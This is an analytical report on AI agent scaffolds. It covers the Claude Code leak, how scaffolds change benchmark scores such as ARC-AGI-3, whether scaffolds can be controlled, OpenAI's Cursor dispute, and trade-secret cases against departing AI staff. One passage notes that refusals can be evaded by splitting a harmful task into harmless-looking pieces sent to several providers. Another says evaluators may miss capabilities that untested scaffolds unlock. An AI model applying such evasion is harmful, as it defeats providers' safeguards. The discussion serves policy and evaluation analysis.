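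Anthropic removed direct copies but left Claw Code online. The software writer Gergely Orosz, whom Engineer's Codex cites, doubted that the company would want the publicity of suing an open-source project for rebuilding a product that AI had largely written. A clean-room rewrite used to take months and cost a great deal, which protected companies regardless of the law. If an AI agent can produce a working imitation overnight, companies largely lose that protection, even if a court later decides that this one was unlawful.

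Takedowns cannot remove what people learned from the code. Barbaste and colleagues used the leaked snapshot to describe Claude Code's design in detail. A similar survey of thirteen open scaffolds had left Claude Code out because its source was unavailable.

### What the leak was worth to rivals

VentureBeat called the code "a literal blueprint" and predicted that competitors would build similar agents for a fraction of the research cost. It pointed to the memory design and to more than 2,500 lines that check commands before they run. Axios thought the leak gave competitors a free engineering education but wouldn't ruin Anthropic. VentureBeat measured what rivals had gained by Claude Code's revenue, which was running at $2.5 billion a year in February. But customers pay for Anthropic's models as well as the scaffold, and the models did not leak.

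The case against the theory that the leak gave rivals a blueprint is that they already had others. OpenAI and Google had published the source code of their own coding agents, Codex and Gemini CLI. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) derives a common architecture from the March 2026 source code of those two and three other open scaffolds. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) finds that Claude Code and five other tools, including the open-source projects Aider and OpenHands, all meet a single definition of an agent scaffold. The six tools therefore share the essential parts, but those parts may not work equally well.

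The smallest scaffold that Barbaste and colleagues examined is mini-SWE-agent, which researchers at Princeton and Stanford built as a baseline. The scores are for SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix real problems reported on GitHub.

| | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source public before the leak | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lines of code | About 100 for the core | About 512,000 | About 1.1 million |
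| Tools | 1 (a command line) | 43 | 25 to 30 |
| Past work | Keeps the whole history | Summaries and three-level memory | Memory that the agent maintains across sessions |
| Control of actions | Limits on cost and steps | User-defined checks, an automatic classifier, then a question to the user | Policy rules, an automatic reviewer and a sealed-off environment |
| Developer's own score, spring 2026 | At least 74% | 72.7% | 69.1% |

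OpenHands reported a higher score than all three, 77.6 percent. The scores can't be used to rank the scaffolds, because the developers used different models and settings and ran the tests at different times. But they suggest that a bare loop around a strong model can score in the same range as a product with half a million lines of code. Barbaste and colleagues conclude that most of the additional code serves other purposes, such as safety, convenience and recovery from errors. A company building a product for paying customers also needs these, so it could still have saved engineering time by reading how Anthropic handled them.

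Some parts of the leaked code were probably more useful to rivals than others. Barbaste and colleagues cite an experiment in which software improved a minimal scaffold and researchers then measured the effect of each component separately. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points to the scaffold's test score and better tools added 3.3, while new instructions to the model lowered the score by 2.3. If this holds more widely, Claude Code's memory design was more useful to rivals than its prompts, many of which people could already read.

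A rival could also benefit from the scaffold without its source code. *Build-and-Find* (2026) ran models from the Chinese company Xiaomi inside the ordinary release of Claude Code, because Xiaomi had no coding agent of its own that met the study's requirements.

Rivals' products became more like Claude Code in the following months. Barbaste and colleagues compared April 2026 versions of several scaffolds with July versions. By July, Codex had adopted, word for word, Claude Code's names for hooks, the points at which users can attach their own commands. It could also import a user's Claude Code sessions. OpenHands had begun accepting Claude Code's plugin format. Deferred tool loading, in which the model gets a tool's full description only when it needs the tool, had spread from one system to three.

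None of this proves that the leak made the difference. Users write hook names and plugin files themselves, so a competitor can learn both from the product. OpenHands' new way of dividing its prompt is a more plausible trace of the leak. Claude Code puts unchanging instructions before changing ones so that Anthropic's servers can reuse their earlier work on the unchanging part. Engineer's Codex recommends this as one of the main lessons of the leaked code, but notes that the Claude Code team had already discussed the technique publicly. The developers of Hermes, another open scaffold, credit four other projects in their code comments, and all four were open source. Copying was normal in this field without any leak. The comparison starts in April, so it can't show whether copying sped up after March.

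The leaked code also soon became outdated. By July, Claude Code had moved from version 2.1.88 to 2.1.206, but Barbaste and colleagues still had only the March snapshot. They found that details such as the number of tools go out of date within weeks, while a scaffold's basic structure lasts. Rivals could already study that structure in open projects.

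## One model, two scaffolds: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

How much a rival gains from copying a scaffold depends on how much the scaffold improves a model. One of the largest measured improvements dates from September 2026, when OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general reasoning, ran Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 test with two scaffolds. According to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard scaffold and 99.9 percent, at a lower cost, with one that used OpenAI's own way of managing context.

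### What the test measures and how the scaffolds differ

ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzle games on a grid. The player gets no instructions and must work out by experiment what each action does and what the goal is. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. Scores measure how efficiently a model plays compared with this baseline, so 62.7 percent isn't the share of games won. People can solve every game, but in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48 percent on the public games. Astra's two scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish.

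The two scaffolds differ in what they show the model again on its next move. ARC Prize's Standard scaffold carries forward whatever notes the model chooses to write. The other, the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the record gets too long, the adapter condenses the older part (compaction). If Astra works out on its twelfth move that a red tile opens a door, that reasoning is still available on the thirteenth with the Provider Adapter, but is lost with the Standard scaffold unless Astra put it in its notes.

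OpenAI had complained about ARC Prize's scaffold in July, after its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent. OpenAI said the scaffold discarded the model's reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again on every move. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with a sixth as much output.

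ARC Prize tested Astra with both scaffolds at six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
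| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. When both scaffolds use the same setting, the gap between them ranges from 36 points at maximum reasoning to 80 points at low reasoning. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than with the Standard scaffold and maximum reasoning.

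### Which score to compare

ARC Prize compares companies' models by their Standard scores because every model then gets the same minimal interface. It also thinks a truly general AI should be able to decide for itself what to write down. OpenAI objects that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that its products run them that way. ARC Prize answered that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels.

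Many outlets compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, although Astra's score was with the Provider Adapter and Sol's was with the Standard scaffold. The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage made this mistake. With the Standard scaffold for both, the improvement is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent, which is still very large.

The Standard score is the right one for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter score is more informative about what people can get out of Astra. The knowledge behind the Provider Adapter score was never secret. OpenAI described both settings in a public post five weeks before Astra's release and advised all developers who use its models to turn them on.

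Outside developers may have done something similar with another company's model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in an open-source scaffold. The model's official score is 30.16 percent. The higher score is self-reported, and the two are comparable only if they come from the same set of games.

### Larger and smaller effects

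An outsider can also get a large gain from a scaffold by spending more on each task. Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, describes a scaffold he built alone over several months. In ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of the game test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. Land's scaffold has models attempt each puzzle up to 29 times, with 21 attempts by GPT-5.2, seven by Google's Gemini 3 and one by Claude Opus 4.5. The models treat the grids as text in some attempts and as pictures in others, and in some they write a program that transforms the grids. GPT-5.2 is then called three more times to compare the reasoning behind all the attempts and choose the two answers that the test allows.

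In February 2026 ARC Prize announced a score of 72.9 percent for this system, at $38.99 a puzzle. GPT-5.2 without the scaffold, at its highest reasoning setting, had scored 52.9 percent at $1.90 a puzzle. The scaffold added 20 points at about twenty times the cost. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, the comparison step solved only seven more of 167 test grids than a majority vote would have, so much of the gain probably comes from making many different attempts.

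Google's AI co-mathematician also uses far more computing than its base model. A coordinating agent divides a problem into several lines of work, and other agents search the literature, write programs and review drafts. Epoch AI runs *FrontierMath*, a set of very hard mathematics problems whose top level, Tier 4, consists of research problems written by professors and postdocs. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems (48 percent), while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had solved 19 percent. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves, so Google's developers never saw them.

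On a tiling problem from Google's internal tests, the scaffold's agents turned the question into a logic puzzle and solved it with standard software, while the bare models tried to find a purely theoretical proof. But the comparison on FrontierMath isn't a clean test of the scaffold. Epoch normally limits how much text a model may generate, but the co-mathematician had no such limit and had up to 48 hours for each problem. It could also call on Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system.

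*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) isolates the scaffold's effect better by keeping the model and the tasks the same. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, one model scored 24.1 percent with a simple starting scaffold and between 33.3 and 60.7 percent with five off-the-shelf ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that changing the scaffold had almost no effect on a model's time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared each commercial product with one of METR's usual scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.5 worked in either Claude Code or a plain ReAct loop, and GPT-5 worked in either Codex or Triframe. When METR resampled the results at random many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7 percent of the samples and Codex in 14.5 percent.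 Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR's test could easily miss a moderate difference. Someone replying for METR to the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR* conceded that its margins of error are large and that it has too few long tasks. Still, the result suggests that once a scaffold gives a strong model the usual tools and a usable record of its work, further engineering may add little unless it also lets the model use more computing. This doesn't explain well why results varied so widely among the five off-the-shelf scaffolds, so the benefit probably also depends on the model and the kind of task.

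Newer models can make a scaffold's extra machinery unnecessary. OpenAI's o1 made it unnecessary to prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Land writes that models released after he submitted his system had already narrowed the gap at a fraction of the cost, and he expects this to continue. In September OpenAI claimed in *GPT-6 Astra* that Astra scored 98 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, four months after the co-mathematician scored 48 percent, though not on exactly the same problems. Extra machinery can also hurt performance. ARC Prize (2026) gave a prize to an ARC-AGI-3 entry whose best run had all its additional parts switched off.

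Memory seems to be different, because even a very capable model can't use earlier reasoning that its scaffold has deleted. Astra is much stronger than Sol, yet it gained at least as much from retained reasoning and compaction (36 points at the maximum setting, compared with Sol's 25 on the public games).

### Scaffolds written by AI

AI systems can now do much of the work of improving a scaffold. In *HarnessFlow* (2026), a coding agent starts with a simple working scaffold and rewrites it. The system scores the result, then picks a promising version for the agent to rewrite next, using the history of earlier attempts. The search is limited to 15 attempts, and the agent never sees the tasks in the final test.

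*Meta-Harness* (2026) compares such a search with the work of human engineers. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its automatically designed scaffold completed 76.4 percent of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, while Terminus-KIRA, a carefully hand-engineered scaffold, completed 74.7 percent. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the automatic scaffold completed 37.6 percent and the next-best reported scaffold completed 35.5 percent.

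The test has only 89 tasks, so each of these leads is about two tasks. The scaffold is also specialised for this test. But several teams were competing for the top of the ranking, and the automatic search ranked second among all scaffolds for Opus 4.6 and first for Haiku 4.5. The automatic search is therefore roughly as good as expert work on this one test.

*MemoHarness* (2026) reports a bigger lead for a scaffold that learns from its own past runs, which scored 80.6 percent on Terminal-Bench against 72.2 percent for Codex. The paper doesn't treat this as a pure comparison of scaffolds, because Codex is a finished product. A search for a better scaffold can also fit it to the quirks of one test. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) uses all 89 Terminal-Bench tasks for its search, so it also tests the resulting scaffold on other tasks and other models.

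A model can build part of its own scaffold during a task. When ARC Prize gave Astra a sealed-off environment for running code, Astra wrote new tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a pathfinding program, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' movements.

### Why scaffolds are hard to control

A company can keep its own scaffold secret more easily than the Claude Code leak suggests. Google runs the co-mathematician on its own servers and gives users only an interface. OpenAI likewise does compaction on its side and doesn't show developers the reasoning it retains. Stopping others from building a scaffold that does the same job is much harder, for several reasons, some stronger than others.

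Building a scaffold takes ordinary programming and little computing power. Land worked alone, with AI tools helping on both design and code. But running a scaffold can be expensive. At Land's official price, one pass through a set of 120 puzzles costs about $4,700. Scaffolds that improve results by making many attempts are limited by what their users can afford, and would become less useful if computing power were scarce. Price does not limit the use of scaffolds that save money, such as the Provider Adapter.

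The ideas are also public. The loop at the core of every coding agent is published, and Land released his full source code, the records of his public test run and a list of what hadn't worked. A newcomer can therefore skip the months he spent on failed designs. Knowing the general idea doesn't guarantee a good scaffold, since off-the-shelf ones ranged from 33 to 61 percent, but anyone who can download them can test them and keep the best.

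A scaffold sends requests over the internet, reads files and runs commands, as do countless programs with no connection to AI, so a customs officer or a security scanner would have nothing distinctive to look for. The company that runs the model has a better chance of detecting one, because it can see long chains of tool requests or thousands of calls about the same puzzles. Anthropic says it noticed large-scale distillation this way. But the company sees only what the scaffold sends, not what it does between calls.

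Companies write private scaffolds whenever they connect a model to their own files, databases and procedures. Thousands of firms probably do this, though nobody keeps a register of them. A government that wanted to license scaffolds would have to find them first, then decide whether a short script that lets a model read invoices counts as one. Most would be of little use to outsiders, since a bank's scaffold, for example, consists largely of connections to that bank's systems. A few may contain general methods that would be very valuable to a competitor, but outsiders can't tell which ones.

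Enforcement is even harder because scaffolds can be rebuilt and adapted quickly. A developer rebuilt the core of Claude Code overnight, and automatic search can adapt a scaffold to a new task in a few attempts. Banning a particular program would therefore achieve little. Banning a general technique, such as summarising old messages, would also affect ordinary products.

The most serious safety problem is that people may get more out of a model by using a scaffold its testers never tried. Sol's official score of 7.8 percent badly understated its ability, and changing two settings was enough to correct that. Testers can reduce this risk by using the best scaffolds they know and allowing a margin for better ones. METR's result is mildly reassuring, since its plain scaffolds did about as well as the commercial ones. But the co-mathematician solved three problems that no previously tested system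 had solved. Land's system raises another problem because it combines models from three companies, each of which can test its own model thoroughly without ever testing the combination. These experiments show that a scaffold can produce surprises, but they don't show how often those would be harmful, because none of them measured dangerous abilities.

### Cutting off the model

A scaffold is useless without a model, so a company that keeps its model on its own servers can still refuse access. OpenAI tried this with Cursor, a popular programming tool whose scaffold works with models from several companies. SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with models on 12 November and would not provide Astra at all.

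OpenAI explains in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cites a contract that Twitter broke after Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The contract with Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) reports that European law offered Cursor little help, because the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, not those a provider drops.

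The cutoff never happened. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new cutoff date, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed Cursor "Grok Build". The tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI mentions stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* notes that almost nothing is known about them. Clubic also repeats TechCrunch's guesses that OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before its stock market launch, and that SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had just bought for $60 billion.

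Even if OpenAI had gone through with the cutoff, it would have been far from complete. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly and entering their own access keys, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. Cursor also offered other models, including Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI unit in July. OpenAI was worried about what SpaceX would do with its technology, not about what Cursor's scaffold could make a model do. The case shows that a company can threaten to withdraw its models from a scaffold, but may have commercial reasons not to follow through.

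Providers can also restrict access without ending it, by limiting how many requests a customer sends, refusing harmful tasks or withholding features. Land's experience gives some idea of how well such limits work, although they weren't aimed at him. In his public test run, 84 percent of his 14,106 calls to GPT-5.2 failed because of rate limits, timeouts and server errors, but his program kept retrying until it finished. In the official run, the privacy mode that ARC Prize used with OpenAI's models disabled tool calls, so Land's scaffold couldn't test and correct its programs as it went. The scaffold still scored 72.9 percent, about three points less than on the public puzzles.

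Withholding retained reasoning from outside developers would probably hurt them more, since their scaffolds can't recreate reasoning they don't receive. It would also make OpenAI's models worse for its customers. Refusing harmful tasks works with any scaffold, unless someone splits a task into harmless-looking pieces and sends them to several companies.

### Open models and deployed systems

Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, no company can close their account, slow their requests or see what the model is doing. Such models can also work in existing scaffolds, and researchers have run Xiaomi's models in Claude Code. The best open models trail the closed ones by only a few months, so denying somebody the newest closed model may not delay them much longer than that, except in fields where open models lag further behind.

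Fogelson and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about AI capabilities as a whole. If cheap models keep catching up, they write, regulation may need the cooperation of many parties or enforcement through hardware, which would take new technology and considerable political will. Hardware controls would affect scaffolds only indirectly. A scaffold itself runs on a laptop, but a large open model needs expensive chips, and a scaffold that makes dozens of attempts needs more of them.

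Regulators can still regulate the organisations that use agents. They can find a hospital or bank and revoke its licence, whichever model it uses and whoever wrote the scaffold. They can require it to test the model and scaffold together, keep records of what the agent does, have a person approve risky actions and report accidents. They can also require a new test when the scaffold changes substantially, which matters if changing two settings can triple a score. The European Union's AI Act already does part of this by basing duties on what a system is for, such as selecting job applicants.

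Such rules make an agent safer where an organisation uses it openly, but they don't stop the scaffold's methods from spreading. They also don't cover a person who runs a downloaded model in a home-made scaffold. The authorities will probably notice that person only if the agent does something already illegal, such as breaking into a server.

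## Trade secret cases against departing AI staff

A company can't take back what its former employees know, though it can cut off a customer's access to its model. Its main legal remedy is trade secret law, which American courts have recently applied to staff leaving Google and Elon Musk's xAI. A court punished a Google engineer who had copied files in bulk. xAI lost its suit against OpenAI because it couldn't connect OpenAI to anything xAI's former engineers had allegedly taken.

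### What counts as a trade secret

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because it is not generally known or easy to find out, and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Tishler (2026) thinks in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that model weights and private training methods comfortably pass this test. The transformer design is not a trade secret because Google published it.

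Trade secret law requires a company to take reasonable steps to protect its secrets, but those steps need not be perfect. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against its former engineer Xuechen Li lists background checks, security training, encrypted laptops and a confidentiality agreement that every employee must sign. The company claims trade secret protection for nearly everything it develops, from training data to know-how.

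Independent discovery is one of two ways the law lets rivals use a company's secret method without permission. A patent holder can stop someone who independently made the same invention, but a trade secret owner can't. If DeepSeek worked out R1's training method for itself, OpenAI has no trade secret claim over that method, however closely it resembles OpenAI's own.

The other is reverse engineering, obtaining a product lawfully and studying it to learn how it works. Its limits are less certain when the product is an online service. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. Tishler thinks a court could apply the same reasoning to distillation, but she knows of no published decision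 that directly addresses the question.

### Skills, files and failed experiments

Employees may take their general skill and experience to the next job, including what they learned at the last employer's expense. An engineer who has become good at finding the one faulty chip that stalls a training run can do the same for a competitor, but she may not take her old employer's code, settings or internal reports. xAI's agreement requires departing staff to return all such material, delete any copies on their own devices and let the company check.

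Leaving without files isn't a complete defence, because a trade secret can be something a person remembers. Tishler imagines a researcher who takes no documents but knows which questions draw the most useful training material out of another company's model. If he uses that knowledge to run his new employer's distillation, he may be misusing a trade secret.

Trade secret law is especially hard to apply to failed experiments. Under the official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for most American states' laws, the results of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work can be trade secrets. Suppose a researcher has spent months learning that a promising change to a model's design stops helping above a certain size, and a colleague at her next company proposes the same change. Warning him may reveal a result that her former employer paid for, but staying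 silent lets her new employer waste money on the experiment. She may not know whether her doubts come from her earlier research or from general experience. Her former employer would also struggle to prove that she had revealed the result, since the only effect of her warning would be that the new company doesn't run the experiment.

### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. From May 2022 to spring 2023 he uploaded confidential material from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account. Reports give different amounts because the case grew. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that prosecutors first cited more than 500 files and later more than 1,000, and that the evidence involved over 2,000 pages.

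According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the files covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems of graphics processors, a specialised network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Google trains its models on this infrastructure, but the files were not mainly about how to train a better model. They were more like a bulky training pipeline than a single idea such as attention.

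While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese startup, and then founded his own company, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, he had an intern use his Google identity card while he was in China to make it look as if he was at the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

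Prosecutors charged Ding with seven counts of trade secret theft, each carrying up to 10 years in prison, and seven of economic espionage, each carrying up to 15. To prove espionage, they also had to show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. A San Francisco jury convicted him on all 14 counts on 29 January 2026. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI.

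On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that, during the months of copying, Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Ding applied to a Chinese state talent programme, for instance, in late 2023, after the uploads had ended.

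The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what he called a systematic and brazen theft. Ding must also pay a $25,000 fine and more than $189,000 in restitution. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

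### xAI against Xuechen Li

Li was one of xAI's first 20 or so engineers. He helped train its Grok models and had access to every part of the company's technology. xAI alleges that on 25 July 2025 he copied confidential files from his work laptop to storage he controlled. He allegedly renamed and compressed files before uploading them, and deleted his browser history and system logs. On the same day, he received the last payment from selling about $7 million of xAI shares. He resigned three days later, having already accepted a job at OpenAI.

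xAI also claims that Li admitted the copying in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. These are one side's allegations, and Li has denied wrongdoing, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. At a hearing in September 2025, his lawyer raised the possibility of a criminal case and Li's right not to incriminate himself.

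xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025. Five days later, in an *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Judge Rita Lin told him to hand over his devices and accounts for examination. She also barred him from any work on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. He couldn't even discuss generative AI with a competitor's staff. OpenAI then withdrew its job offer.

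This was fast for a court, but it came nearly six weeks after the alleged copying, which was enough time to send the files anywhere. There appears to be no public report of a final judgment in the case against Li.

### What xAI had to show about OpenAI

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI. It alleged that OpenAI had hired at least eight xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets, and had encouraged Li and another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, to take source code. xAI pointed out that several of the departing employees had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It claimed that the recruiter had sent Li a link to a storage location the day before Li uploaded the code, and that Li had revealed secrets in a presentation during the hiring process.

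OpenAI answered in its *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) that the link led to paperwork about pay and benefits and that the presentation never happened. xAI itself said that Li had uploaded the code to his personal account, not to OpenAI's link. Fraiture had deleted his copy before he started at OpenAI. OpenAI argued that hiring people who once had access to secrets doesn't show that anyone misused them.

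At this stage a judge asks whether the plaintiff's factual claims, if true, would make out a case. Lin decided on 24 February 2026 that xAI's would not. Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026) quotes her ruling: "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself." xAI had to give facts suggesting that OpenAI had acquired or used the secrets, or had induced the engineers to steal them. According to Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI*, a lawyer's analysis of the ruling, such facts might include a recruiter's instruction to bring confidential files, a job offer that depended on them, or signs of xAI's methods in OpenAI's products.

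xAI's early success against Li weakened this second case. Because the restraining order had kept him out of OpenAI, xAI couldn't plausibly argue that he had used the code there.

xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence. Lin refused, because it should have investigated before suing, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports. xAI filed a revised complaint in March, and on 15 June she dismissed that too, calling further attempts "futile", according to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*. Asking a job candidate about past work, she ruled, is a routine part of hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging theft. xAI can't refile the suit, so it would need a successful appeal to revive it.

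Even with a stronger complaint, xAI would have had trouble proving that its trade secrets were used. If a competitor suddenly contacts all of a firm's customers, the firm can guess that someone took its customer list. A stolen training method leaves no such visible sign in a chatbot's answers. Mondaq suggests that plaintiffs look for unexpected jumps in capability, suspiciously similar features or revealing patent applications. But a jump is weak evidence, because several groups reached similar reasoning methods within months. A court can order a company to open its records (discovery), but only if the plaintiff's case survives long enough.

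### Files leave traces and ideas don't

The three cases differ in what the accuser had to prove as well as in the evidence.

| | United States v. Ding | xAI v. Li | xAI v. OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What left the company | More than 2,000 pages on chips and supercomputer software | Source code and other files, allegedly | The same code, and secrets in a presentation, allegedly |
| Main evidence | Uploads to a personal account, statements to investors | Copying from a work laptop, an alleged written admission | Timing of departures, messages with a recruiter |
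| Central question | Did he knowingly steal secrets to benefit someone other than Google? | Did he take or keep confidential material? | Did OpenAI acquire or use the secrets, or induce the theft? |
| Result by late 2026 | Just under a year in prison, under appeal | Temporary restrictions, no reported final judgment | Dismissed without permission to refile |

Prosecutors didn't have to show that Zhisuan built anything with Google's files, because copying them with the required intent was already a crime. But xAI had to connect OpenAI to the secrets, and it knew much less about what happened inside OpenAI than on its own laptops.

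The alleged presentation came closest to a transfer of ideas, but xAI failed to show that Li disclosed secrets in it. A job candidate can explain in a few minutes how his team stopped a training run from failing. If nobody records the conversation, his old employer will probably never learn of it. Ding could have told investors the general principles of Google's system from memory, which would have been much harder to prosecute, but he could hardly have remembered 2,000 pages of technical detail.

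### Restrictions on changing jobs

A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a time, whether or not they took anything, so the employer doesn't have to prove theft. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, has refused to enforce almost all such clauses since 1872. Since 2024 this rule has expressly covered clauses signed in other states.

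Californian courts also reject a doctrine called inevitable disclosure. In states that accept it, a company can argue that a former employee's new job is so similar to the old one that the employee cannot avoid using the company's secrets. A Californian appeals court refused to adopt the doctrine in 2002, reasoning that it would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete clause.

Britain allows non-compete clauses that go no further than reasonably necessary to protect a legitimate business interest. In April 2025 *Business Insider* reported that Google DeepMind had bound some of its British staff to such clauses for six months, or a year for some senior researchers, and kept paying them during that time. An employer can get a similar result with garden leave, a notice period in which the employee stays on the payroll but does no work. Fraiture was on garden leave from xAI when he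 deleted the code.

Such a delay makes a researcher's knowledge less valuable but not worthless, much as an embargo does with a paper's findings. The settings of a particular training run may be useless after a year, but a method such as Chinchilla scaling would still be valuable unless others had found it by then.

The best evidence on how non-competes affect inventors comes from outside AI. Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute. *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming, used patent records to follow inventors there and in states that still refused to enforce non-competes. It found that Michigan inventors became about 8 percent less likely to change employers, relative to inventors in the other states. The effect was stronger for narrow specialists, as many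 AI researchers are. A later study by Marx, Jasjit Singh and Fleming found that the change also drove inventors, especially those with the most influential work, to states that did not enforce non-competes. Strict non-competes may therefore push some of the most valuable people out of a region.

*Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), by Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei, examines changes in how strictly noncompetes were enforced across all American states from 1991 to 2014. It estimates that an average-sized move towards stricter enforcement reduced patenting by 16 to 19 percent over the next ten years. Stricter enforcement also reduced job changes and the founding of new companies in innovative industries, which suggests that knowledge spread more slowly. If companies invested more in research because they expected their staff to stay, the gain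 was too small to make up for the loss.

These figures may not carry over directly to AI. A company whose staff can't leave for a competitor may keep an invention secret instead of patenting it, so patents can fall more than innovation does. AI laboratories also publish or conceal many methods without patenting them, and most of the clauses in question last a year or less. But the research suggests a trade-off, because the job changes that carry secrets to a competitor also help people combine ideas from different places.

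### How far the law reaches

Trade secret law works best against people who copy files in bulk. Investigators can find the uploads, and a court can jail the person responsible or keep him out of a competitor's office while experts search his devices. The law can also make it expensive to hire someone for a former employer's secrets. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, shares worth about $245 million to settle a suit over files that an engineer had taken before Uber hired him. Companies now have good reason to tell recruits to bring nothing with them, and OpenAI dropped Li within weeks of the accusation.

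Nobody has measured how many thefts such cases prevent. Ding's sentence is short compared with the potential value of a large company's AI technology. He was sentenced more than four years after his first upload, by which time many training methods would have been out of date.

A court can punish the person who reveals an idea, but can't make the idea secret again. Someone who learns it later, without reason to know that it was stolen, is generally not liable for using it before finding out. An American judge also can't easily make a company in China delete a file. Sanctions can cut the company off from American money and suppliers, but it may still have the information. If a second laboratory finds the same method through its own experiments, the first has no claim against it, however much the first spent on keeping the method secret.

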